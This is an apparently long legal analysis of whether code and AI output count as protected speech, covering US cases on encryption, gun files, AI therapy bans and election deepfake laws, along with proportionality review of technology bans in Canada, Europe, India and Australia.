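In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. The Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. The majority held that encryption source code was expression because cryptographers used it to state hypotheses and review each other's work. The dissenting judge considered it a building tool. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the ruling is not binding.

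The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the same export rules, and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, even if most people cannot understand it. The court compared code to a musical score.

A challenger can lose even if code counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can convey information between programmers, but it upheld the federal ban on such programs under intermediate scrutiny. The ban applied because the program could make a computer unlock a disc, and the court did not consider that ability speech.

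*Defense Distributed* raised an earlier question, whether code is speech. The company publishes files for printing guns at home, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm. The company argued that all code is speech.

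The Third Circuit rejected that argument in February 2026. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, though nobody has a right to do it. She also disagreed with *Junger*'s comparison, because a musical score has no purely functional use and cannot perform a task by itself. A court must now look at several facts:

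- what kind of code it is, for example source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The company lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining what the files did or expressed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those facts, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether New Jersey's law was overbroad or whether files for printed guns can be speech.

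Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find the code expressive enough. Defense Distributed (2026) sees a conflict among the appeals courts, and in August 2026 it asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more".

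If other courts follow the Third Circuit, states will find it easier to defend bans on making a tool. A trained voice model consists largely of numbers that no programmer reads for ideas, so its developer might struggle to show that the model itself is expression. The developer has a better argument if the state bans the model because of what people say with it. A ban on printing presses would plainly restrict speech even though a press is a machine, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

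### Is AI output speech, and whose?

AI systems often produce words or pictures, which usually count as speech when a person makes them. The dispute is about whether AI output has a speaker. Those who favor protection have proposed three possible speakers.

The first is the developer. xAI argued in its Colorado suit that the state's AI Act would force it to change "speech-based editorial decisions" that its staff made while building its model. *Moody* offers some support, since the majority regarded a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. However, Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a human has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful.

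FIRE, a free speech group, emphasizes that users choose the words they use to put ideas or questions to a chatbot. This argument is convincing for a comedian who uses the software much as a cartoonist uses a pen, but weaker for someone who types "hello" and receives a thousand words of advice.

Readers may also have a right to receive information, regardless of who or what produced it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the concern that, without such protection, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. It also describes how Character.AI used the First Amendment to defend itself against lawsuits over harm to users.

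The opposing view is that speech requires someone who means to communicate something, and that a model generating likely words has no such intent. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, left the question open when she refused, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

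The example ban mostly avoids this problem because the comedian, the patient and the studio all decide what they want to express, and AI helps them express it. The problem matters much more for a ban on chatbots that hold conversations by themselves.

### What does *Chiles v. Salazar* mean for bans on AI therapy?

In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, sought an injunction. She accepted that the state could ban physical methods and challenged the law only as it applied to her conversations with clients. The lower courts thought the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech incidentally, so they applied rational-basis review and ruled against her.

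In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Colorado argued that talk therapy was a "treatment", but Gorsuch replied that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by giving it another name. It also did not matter that the law mostly regulated conduct, because the law restricted only speech in Chiles's case. A restriction on speech counts as incidental in two situations:

- The speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell illegal goods.
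- The law forbids an act for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for instance, also stops a protester from burning a flag.

Colorado's law fit neither description. It also favored one view, because a counselor could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but could not help him try to change it. The Court did not finally strike the law down. CAFE, a legal commentary site, says that the trial court must now apply strict scrutiny and that Colorado will have difficulty meeting it.

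The ruling matters for technology law because several states have restricted AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. These bans may differ considerably, since Tennessee's rule concerns only how a chatbot presents itself.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* goes further. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling and records but may not let it detect emotions or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients. In a professional setting, that term includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

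*Chiles* did not involve AI, so what it means for Illinois is a matter of inference. These points favor a challenger:

- Illinois can no longer assume that a court will treat conversation as conduct because the statute calls it therapy.
- The law depends on the subject of the conversation, since a chatbot may discuss cooking but may not treat depression.
- The law exempts religious counseling and peer support. A challenger could argue, as in *Brown*, that the state tolerates similar risks from other speakers.
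- Gorsuch doubted that states have a long tradition of licensing counselors, because the first such bill apparently dates from 1976.

Illinois also has good arguments. Its law does not favor one view about mental health. Gorsuch himself wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and Illinois's law requires a qualified person to conduct the therapy. In a concurrence, Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor suggested that courts might apply less than strict scrutiny to health care rules that regulate a subject without taking sides, but they left the question for another case, and they are only two of nine justices. The state could also argue that a chatbot is not speaking.

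Illinois's ban therefore looks easier to defend than Colorado's, though the result could depend on who sues. A therapist who wants to use an AI system to write to her clients has speech rights of her own, but a chatbot company must first persuade the court that the chatbot's output is someone's speech.

Much may depend on what a company calls its product. Newsday reports that Earkick, which makes a cartoon panda chatbot, first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word after users did so in reviews. Its website described the panda as an "empathetic AI counselor". The company later dropped therapy and medical terms again and called the panda a "chatbot for self care". Its co-founder called Illinois's law "very muddy". A state would run much less constitutional risk by punishing false claims to be a licensed therapist than by regulating the conversation itself.

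Disclosure rules are also safer. According to Quartz (2026), Utah lets therapy chatbots operate but requires them to disclose that they are AI. *Chiles* preserved more lenient review for laws that make businesses state plain facts in commercial speech, and it is a plain fact that a chatbot is AI.

### Does free speech law now block ordinary regulation?

Critics argue that almost every business communicates through words or data, so a strict free speech rule lets companies challenge laws that have little to do with censorship. Justice Stephen Breyer made this argument in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. He warned that judges might again replace legislatures' economic choices with their own.

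Justice Jackson, the only dissenter in *Chiles*, feared that talk therapy could become "effectively unregulatable" (quoted by CAFE). The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the damage extends beyond the gay and transgender teenagers most directly affected. It describes the case as the first in which a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy had to meet strict scrutiny.

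Companies are already testing how far the ruling goes. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit by RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. New York banned such software when it coordinates prices among landlords. RealPage claims that its recommendations are advice, and that the ban is content-based because it applies only to the topic of rent. New York answers that the software helps landlords fix prices, which is unlawful conduct, and that computer code is functional. xAI also makes free speech arguments in its Colorado suit, and it has sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. Masnick and Gellis cover the Minnesota suit in *strict scrutiny*, on the blog Techdirt.

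Defenders of *Chiles* reply that the Court only applied existing rules. NetChoice, whose members benefit from strong speech protection, calls Colorado's defense a "labeling game" that the justices saw through. Gorsuch argued that if a state could ban whatever speech it considered substandard care, lawmakers in the 1950s could have forbidden counselors to affirm gay clients, since psychiatrists then classified homosexuality as a disorder. Fraud and malpractice suits remain available. A malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and the Court thought such requirements leave room for legitimate speech.

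The reply is persuasive for laws that take sides in a debate, as Colorado's did. It is less reassuring for New York, which wants to stop price-fixing and has no obvious interest in suppressing an opinion about rent. Still, most of the critics' evidence is predictions and court filings. RealPage's request for an injunction was still pending in July 2026, and Graves and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the fears are justified. In *Defense Distributed*, the Third Circuit also refused to treat software as speech automatically. But it ruled seven weeks before *Chiles*, and software companies can now argue that "functional" is another of the labels that Gorsuch rejected.

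## Proportionality review outside the United States

A US court reviewing a technology ban first chooses a level of scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case. Courts in Canada, India and most of Europe instead use proportionality review, which asks much the same questions about almost any law that limits a protected right. If a comedian challenged a ban on free speech grounds and a film studio challenged it on freedom to do business, the court would apply the same basic test to both claims, although it might review the ban more strictly in the comedian's case.

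### What are the four steps?

The Supreme Court of Canada gave the best-known version of the test in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with a few small vials of hashish oil. Under a federal drug law, a person who possessed a narcotic had to prove that he did not mean to sell it, or a court would convict him of intending to traffic. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects the presumption of innocence, but it also permits "reasonable limits" on rights if they are "prescribed by law" and the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. Chief Justice Brian Dickson turned that clause into a series of steps, and the government must satisfy each one:

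1. **Legitimate aim.** The law's purpose must be important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. **Suitability.** The law must have a rational connection to that purpose.
3. **Necessity.** The law must limit the right as little as possible.
4. **Fair balance.** The good that the law does must outweigh the harm to the people whose right it limits.

The drug law failed the suitability test. The Court agreed that trafficking was a serious problem, but a tiny amount of a drug is poor evidence that its owner plans to sell it.

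Before applying the four steps, a court checks that the restriction is "prescribed by law," meaning that it has a legal basis people can find and understand well enough to foresee how it will affect them. This requirement is similar to the American vagueness doctrine, but it also bars officials from imposing restrictions without any legal authority.

Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union has similar requirements. A limit on a right must be "provided for by law", must be necessary, and must genuinely serve either a public interest that the EU recognizes or the rights of other people. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, so a law that destroyed a right would be invalid however good its purpose.

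### How does necessity differ from American tailoring?

On paper, the necessity step resembles strict scrutiny, because both ask whether a milder measure would have worked. In practice there are three important differences:

- Courts often give the legislature more leeway. In *RJR-MacDonald v Canada* (1995), Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that a law passes if it falls within "a range of reasonable alternatives". A court should not reject it just because the judges can imagine a better one. That is closer to American intermediate scrutiny.
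- The court does not have to classify the law first. An American judge would need to decide whether the example ban is content-based, which is hard. A Canadian judge could skip that question, although she would still protect political satire more strongly than an advertisement.
- A law that passes the necessity step can still fail the fair balance step. American tailoring has no separate stage at which a court asks whether the mildest effective law is worth its cost.

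### Where did five restrictions fail?

The five measures below were all broad, but they failed for different reasons.

| Measure | Year of ruling | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey's block on all of Google Sites | 2012 | Not set out in law |
| Barcelona's cap on ride-hailing licences | 2023 | One aim was not legitimate; otherwise suitability and necessity |
| Canada's ban on tobacco advertising | 1995 | Necessity |
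| India's ban on banking for cryptocurrency businesses | 2020 | Proportionality as a whole, for lack of evidence of harm |
| France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia | 2025 | Necessity |

In 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on a website whose owner was charged with insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Ahmet Yıldırım, who had no connection with that website, published his academic work on another site hosted by the same service, Google Sites. Turkey's telecommunications authority recommended blocking the whole service, and a court refused to restore Yıldırım's access because it considered a full block the only way to block the offending site, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Ahmet Yildirim v. Turkey*. In April 2012 he still could not reach his own pages.

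The European Court of Human Rights held that the block was not "prescribed by law" because nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Turkish block on Google site breached Article 10 rights, rules Strasbourg* (2013) explains. Turkish law allowed courts to block a site suspected of certain crimes, but nobody suspected Yıldırım's site or Google Sites itself. The Court also raised concerns similar to those considered in the necessity step. The Turkish courts had not considered a less drastic block, and nobody had told Google Sites about the order or given it a chance to object, according to *Yildirim v. Turkey* by Justice Initiative, which had filed comments in the case.

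**Ride-hailing.** Barcelona's metropolitan authority required ride-hailing companies to hold a local licence as well as a national one, and it capped local licences at one for every 30 taxi licences. Companies argued that this violated their freedom under EU law to set up a business. In *Prestige and Limousine* (C-50/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that keeping taxis profitable was an economic goal that could not justify the restriction. Managing traffic and protecting the environment were legitimate aims, but the authority had not shown that the cap would help with either. It could also have tried milder measures, such as emission limits or restrictions at certain times and places.

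The Court said that a second, local licence could be lawful if the authority used objective criteria that companies knew in advance and did not repeat checks that the national authorities had already made.

**Tobacco advertising.** In 1988 Canada's Parliament banned nearly all tobacco advertising but left cigarettes legal. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *RJR-MacDonald* by five votes to four. It accepted reducing smoking as a legitimate aim, and most of the judges accepted that advertising probably increased smoking. But Parliament could have banned only advertisements that linked smoking to a lifestyle or appealed to children, and let companies tell adult smokers about their brands. The government had not shown that a partial ban would work less well. It had also withheld documents about the alternatives it had considered, which made it hard to believe that only a total ban would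 work.

**Cryptocurrency.** In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, told the institutions it regulated to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies and to close existing accounts, as the country's Supreme Court recounted in *Internet And Mobile Association Of India v. Reserve Bank Of India* (2020). The order did not criminalize owning bitcoin, but exchanges need banks to take in and pay out ordinary money. *Let's Trade Crypto* (Dewan and Naik, 2020) says the order effectively banned trading.

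The Court agreed that the RBI had the power to regulate virtual currencies but held that it had gone too far. The main reason, according to CMS's *Supreme Court of India lifts ban on cryptocurrency exchanges* (2020), was that virtual currencies had caused no visible damage to the banks that the RBI regulated. The government had not settled on a policy either. Its committees had drafted one bill to regulate cryptocurrency and another to ban it. The Court did not clearly assign the failure to one step of the proportionality test. A lack of evidence of harm weakens the state's case both that a measure is necessary and that its benefits outweigh its burdens.

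Deadly riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, in May 2024. France's prime minister ordered a block on TikTok there on May 14 and lifted it on May 29. The Conseil d'État (2025), the country's highest administrative court, annulled his decision the following April.

The challengers argued that he had no legal authority for the block, because the statute on states of emergency allows officials to block only services that incite or glorify terrorism. The court rejected that argument, relying on a doctrine of "exceptional circumstances" that French judges developed during the First World War. The doctrine lets officials exceed their normal powers if they have no other way to respond. The court considered this case law old and settled enough to count as a foreseeable legal basis.

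The court then held that officials may block an entire service in an emergency only if the block is indispensable and no milder technical measure is available at the time. The block may last only as long as they need to find and introduce a milder measure. The court accepted that TikTok's algorithms had spread calls for violence very quickly and that a temporary block was justified. But the prime minister had tied the block's length to the unrest, with no end date and no duty to look for alternatives, such as switching off certain features. The same block might have been lawful if he had limited it to the time needed to find an alternative.

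The ruling came too late to help TikTok's users. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, an urgent-applications judge had refused to suspend the block while it was in force because the challengers had not shown that it would harm them immediately. The judge also noted that other social networks remained available. The later ruling could help future governments, since it confirms that they may block a network without specific legislation. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly expand emergency powers. That concern is reasonable, although the court's conditions would be hard to meet for a long block.

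### Which broad bans passed?

The EU has banned the sale of snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip, since 1992. Sweden, where the product is traditional, has an exemption. Swedish Match, a manufacturer, challenged the ban twice, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2004 and 2018. The company's best argument was that the ban was inconsistent because cigarettes remained legal. By 2018, the company could also point to studies suggesting that snus was much less harmful than cigarettes and might help smokers quit.

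The Court replied that snus was still addictive and harmful, that it was new to most of the EU's market and attractive to young people, and that it might lead them to smoking. Scientists disagreed about some of these risks, so the legislature could rely on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before it is clear how serious a danger is. In 2004 the Court also said that warnings or product standards would be less effective than a ban, because they would let a harmful product become established in the market.

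In *RJR-MacDonald*, by contrast, the Canadian government lost because it could not show that a partial advertising ban would fail. The EU legislature did not have to prove that about snus, because the Court of Justice asks only whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" when the legislature makes complex political, economic and medical judgments. The kind of right also matters, because an advertising ban restricts expression, while the snus ban mainly restricts trade.

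A broad ban on speech can also survive proportionality review. The United Kingdom forbids political advertising on television and radio. Regulators applied the ban to an animal rights group's proposed broadcast about the treatment of primates, even though the group was neither rich nor supporting a party. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The court noted that Parliament had examined narrower versions and concluded that wealthy groups would get around them, that British judges had reviewed the ban carefully, and that the group could still use newspapers and the internet.

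India's central bank also won a later case. During the pandemic, it refused to let an Indian company broker the sale of protective medical equipment from China to the United States, because India had banned exports of such goods. In *Akshay N Patel v. Reserve Bank of India & Anr* (2021), the Supreme Court of India applied all four steps of the proportionality test and upheld the restriction. It gave weight to the bank's role as a regulator and to the need to protect medical supplies in an emergency.

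### How have courts treated India's bans on online games for money?

India's Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which Parliament passed in August 2025, bans all online games played for real money, including games of skill such as rummy, but allows e-sports and social games without stakes. It took effect on May 1, 2026, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*. Gaming companies call the ban disproportionate and overbroad. The Supreme Court has collected their cases, and Nath reported in Metro Vaartha in August 2026 that it had agreed to hear final arguments. The Court has not yet ruled.

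The Court has already upheld similar bans by two states. The high courts of Tamil Nadu and Karnataka had struck those bans down, partly because they considered them disproportionate. On May 27, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed both decisions in *State of Tamil Nadu v Junglee Games*. It reasoned in three stages, as SCC Online's *Betting on games of skill is gambling, not business* (2026) explains:

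1. A player who stakes money on an uncertain result is betting, even if the game requires skill.
2. Betting falls outside legitimate commerce.
3. The constitutional right to carry on a trade therefore does not protect it.

If no right is at stake, a court has nothing to weigh against the state's interest. Supreme Court Observer's *From Skill to Stakes* calls this reasoning somewhat circular. The companies' whole argument was that skill gaming is legitimate business, so the Court decided the dispute by how it classified skill gaming. The US Supreme Court did the opposite in *Chiles*, where it refused to let Colorado avoid free speech review by calling conversation a treatment.

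The Indian court also said the bans were not disproportionate. It held that the power to regulate betting includes the power to prohibit it, and it accepted the states' evidence of addiction, debt and suicide. Neither point required a comparison with milder rules, such as deposit limits. The ruling shows that a broad ban can survive, but it is weak evidence that these bans would survive a full four-step review.

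The Court did put one limit on what counts as betting. It distinguished a chess tournament with a fixed entry fee and a prize set in advance from a rummy site whose prizes come from the players' stakes. *From Skill to Stakes* questions whether this line is clear enough, since many contests combine fees, prizes and uncertain results.

*Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Court dismissed requests to review the ruling. The companies now have little chance of defeating the national Act by relying on their right to trade. A better argument is that Parliament lacked the power to pass it. *Junglee Games* treats betting as a subject for the states, so Parliament needs some other source of power.

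### Will Australia's minimum age for social media survive?

Since December 2025, Australian law has required ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for failing to do so. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, challenged the law, and the High Court of Australia heard the case on November 3 and 4, 2026. The Associated Press's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) says a ruling will probably take months.

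Australia has no national bill of rights, so the challengers to its under-16 social media ban rely on a freedom of political communication that the High Court has found to be implied in the constitution. According to *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban* (Sinha, 2026), the government accepts that the ban limits this freedom but argues that the limit is proportionate. Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* explains that the Court must consider whether the ban is reasonably effective, whether a less restrictive law could do the same job, and whether protecting children is worth the burden on political communication.

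Both sides face difficulties. The government blames the platforms' design for seven risks to children, including addictive use, lost sleep and depression. That invites the reply that it could have regulated the design instead. The government has also admitted that the ban is less effective than it hoped, because many children get past the age checks. Reddit, whose lawyer called the law "ill-targeted", must show that the burden is serious even though children can still read much online content without an account. The government's lawyer described the burden as "indirect in nature and modest in extent".

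An earlier challenge by an individual, Ms Kelly, is weak evidence of how the case will end. In December 2025 a judge refused to let her file it and remarked that her arguments were hard to follow, according to the High Court of Australia's *Kelly v The Commonwealth of Australia & Anor* (2026).

### How would the example ban fare?

The example ban is a published statute, so it has a legal basis. The word "imitates" might be too vague for people to foresee what the ban covers, but courts outside the United States seldom strike down a statute for that reason alone. A judge would more likely choose a reasonable meaning and continue the review.

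The legislature's stated reasons could matter, because preventing fraud and sexual humiliation is a legitimate aim and protecting the governor from mockery is not. The ban is also suitable, at least in part. A measure does not have to solve the whole problem, and this one would discourage some fraudsters and remove some of their tools from the market.

The ban would probably fail the necessity test. The state could instead forbid people to use an AI imitation to deceive someone for gain, or to make sexual images of a real person without consent. These rules would cover the caller and the colleague's harasser without restricting the comedian, the patient or the studio.

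The state might answer that narrower rules are harder to enforce, since a fraudster can claim that he was joking or produce a forged consent form. The overbreadth example used invented figures of 600 harmful imitations and 400 lawful ones. Suppose that the broad ban would stop all 600 harmful imitations and the narrower rules would stop 540. If an alternative must be exactly as effective as the ban, the narrower rules do not count as one, and the ban passes the necessity step. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that requirement in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren* (2009), so the ban might still fail that step in Canada.

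Under the stricter definition, a court would weigh the harm the broad ban prevents against the lawful uses it blocks. The ban prevents 60 more harmful imitations than the narrower rules do, but it also blocks 400 lawful ones, including every sentence a patient speaks in his own voice. A court would very likely find that disproportionate. It might decide differently if each of the 60 harmful imitations emptied a pensioner's bank account and the 400 lawful ones were trivial jokes, so the decision depends on values as much as evidence.

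### Are judges second-guessing policy?

Critics object that this kind of judgment belongs to elected legislators. In his dissent in *RJR-MacDonald*, Justice Gérard La Forest argued that courts are poorly equipped to choose among policies that depend on disputed social science, and that Parliament did not have to wait for definite proof of how advertising affects smokers. A second objection is that the interests being balanced, such as a patient's voice and a pensioner's savings, have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court once compared weighing unlike interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

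Defenders of proportionality review reply that courts usually defer when the evidence is uncertain and the legislature has a record that supports its choice. The British government could point to years of parliamentary work on political advertising, whereas the Canadian government withheld its documents and India's central bank could not identify one bank that cryptocurrency had damaged. On this view, judges mostly check whether the state can show that it studied the problem. That describes these cases fairly well but not perfectly, since four of the nine Canadian judges would have upheld the tobacco ban on the same record, and eight of the 17 European judges would have rejected Britain's ban on political advertising.

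Evidence about new technologies is almost always uncertain, so if courts deferred to legislatures whenever the evidence was uncertain, a legislature could justify nearly any ban by acting early. EU courts have tried to prevent this. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on feeding farm animals an antibiotic that might have made bacteria resistant to human medicines, even though the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. But the court said that authorities may not rely on a "purely hypothetical" danger and must first assess the risk as thoroughly as they can.

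A legislature that relied on early reports of voice-cloning fraud could probably meet that standard for a rule against cloning voices to deceive people. It would struggle to do so for a ban that also covers hospitals, unless it had some evidence that criminals were misusing patients' voices. In its 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, the European Commission also said that authorities should review precautionary measures as new scientific evidence appears.

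## What courts did with recent bans on AI content and online services

Between August 2025 and October 2026, US courts ruled on at least seven state laws that restrict AI-made content or online services. Challengers won some kind of order against six of them, though not always because the law was too broad.

| Law | What it restricts | What the latest court did | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 | Deceptive election content | Blocked it for the plaintiffs, August 2025 | Free speech and vagueness |
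| California's AB 2655 | Platforms that carry such content | Struck it down, August 2025 | Preemption |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Deceptive election content | Struck it down, January 2026 | Free speech |
| Montana's deepfake law | Deceptive election content | Blocked it for the plaintiffs, September 2026 | Free speech |
| Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law | Deceptive election content | Left it in force, February 2026 | Challengers sued too late |
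| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Tools that make fake nude images | Paused it, October 2026 | No reasons given |
| Minnesota's prediction market ban | Markets for betting on events | Suspended it, July 2026 | Preemption |

### California's ban on deceptive election content

California passed AB 2839 in 2024 to keep deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures, out of elections. The law covered digital audio or video that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it showed. It banned publishing this material if it showed a candidate doing or saying something she had not and was "reasonably likely" to harm her reputation or her chances of election. Other clauses covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that might undermine confidence in a result.

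Anyone who received such content could sue, even if it had not harmed them, and could seek damages from a person who had only republished it. Satire was legal only if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated.

Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr. Reagan", had used AI to clone Kamala Harris's voice for a parody of a campaign ad. He challenged the law on the day the governor signed it and won a preliminary injunction about two weeks later. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, joined his challenge. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* on August 29, 2025.

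Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. Legislators had pointed to real examples, including robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote. But the state also had to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez named several narrower laws that it could have written:

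- It could have banned only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation.
- It could have banned only false statements about facts that anyone can check, such as the date or place of voting.
- It could have let only candidates sue, and only if false speech that the Constitution does not protect had actually harmed them.

Mendez also mentioned fact-checking and public education. California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, which lets users of the platform X add corrections to posts, and X's chatbot Grok were already countering them. Mendez concluded that California had no substantial evidence that milder measures would fail.

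That conclusion follows because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state. Mendez noted that a candidate can already sue for defamation, but in practice that remedy comes too late if a fake appears two days before the vote, because the court won't rule until long after the election.

### Was AB 2839 too broad or too selective?

Mendez found the law too broad because it covered harmless and even constitutionally protected fakes along with harmful ones. He also objected that it banned fakes that made a candidate look worse but allowed equally false ones that made her look heroic. He called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow. California could have fixed this by banning flattering fakes too, but then the law would have covered even more speech.

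California relied on *Moody*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that requires courts to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. Mendez answered that a law that favors one viewpoint does so every time officials apply it, so its lawful applications cannot save it. Because the law was selective, the plaintiffs did not have to catalog its applications, a requirement that has defeated other facial challenges since *Moody*.

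California argued that the law did not affect the plaintiffs because parody is not presented as authentic. The state had weakened this argument earlier by saying that a voter might mistake the Harris video for a real advertisement. At the final hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez treated her refusal as evidence that the law was vague, because if the state could not classify the video that had started the lawsuit, ordinary people could hardly classify their own.

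Another reason he found "electoral prospects" vague was that nobody can know in advance whether some videos will "harm" a candidate. For example, a satirical video that shows a candidate calling for open borders may lose her some votes and win her others.

Mendez ruled against the law even though it allowed satire that carried a label. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez replied that the law would then require labels on jokes and not on serious attempts to deceive.

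Mendez found the whole law invalid, but his order protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement by California. Other satirists could cite his reasoning in their own suits.

### How AB 2655 lost on different grounds

California's companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and to give users a way to report it. X, Kohls, The Babylon Bee and the video site Rumble sued. Mendez struck down this law too in August 2025, but he relied on Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether the law violated free speech.

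A better definition of "materially deceptive" would not have changed that result, because a state law that makes a platform legally responsible for its users' posts can conflict with Section 230 however few kinds of post it covers.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive media in an election year with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote. The law allowed such media if it carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee also challenged this law, and in January 2026 a federal judge held that it violated the First Amendment.

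In September 2026, a court barred Montana from enforcing its election deepfake law against the people who had sued, but the state can still enforce it against everyone else.

The California and Hawaii laws shared some drafting problems. Harm to a candidate's reputation could trigger both laws, although much lawful campaigning is meant to damage an opponent's reputation. Defamation law also covers reputational harm, but it requires a false statement of fact and, for public figures, proof that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Neither state allowed convincing parody without a label. A test based on whether content seems real does not protect satirists, since a cloned voice is funny partly because it sounds real.

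Hawaii's law shows that a state-of-mind requirement is not enough by itself. A satirist knows that her video is fake and that it may embarrass the governor, so a recklessness requirement does little to protect her.

### Why is Minnesota's election law still in force?

In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law applied only if the person spreading it knew it was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and the person depicted had not consented. Kohls also challenged this law, joined by Mary Franson, a state legislator.

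This time the challengers waited 16 months after the state enacted the law to sue. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, agreed in February 2026. The delay suggested that the challengers did not urgently need protection. The trial judge reasoned that they could have sued on the day the law was enacted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) repeated this point in the nudification case. The trial judge also found that the statute did not cover Kohls's videos, which he labels as parody.

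The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional, so the ruling does not show that Minnesota wrote a better law than California did. Minnesota's law has stronger requirements of knowledge and intent, but it also depends on harm to a candidate.

X filed a separate lawsuit in 2025, arguing that the law was too vague for platforms to follow, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s X lawsuit alleges Minnesota’s ‘deepfake’ ban censors free speech* reported. According to the complaint, which the Star Tribune also quotes, a platform could be prosecuted for leaving up a doubtful post but not for removing a lawful one. This could create a chilling effect when a company decides what other people may publish, but the argument does not show how many lawful posts platforms have removed. The law was still in force in July 2026, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026) in *xAI sues Minnesota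 over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*.

### What does Minnesota's nudification law forbid?

Nudification software turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic picture of that person undressed. Most laws on fake sexual images punish whoever makes or shares them. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban the tools themselves. The bill passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0.

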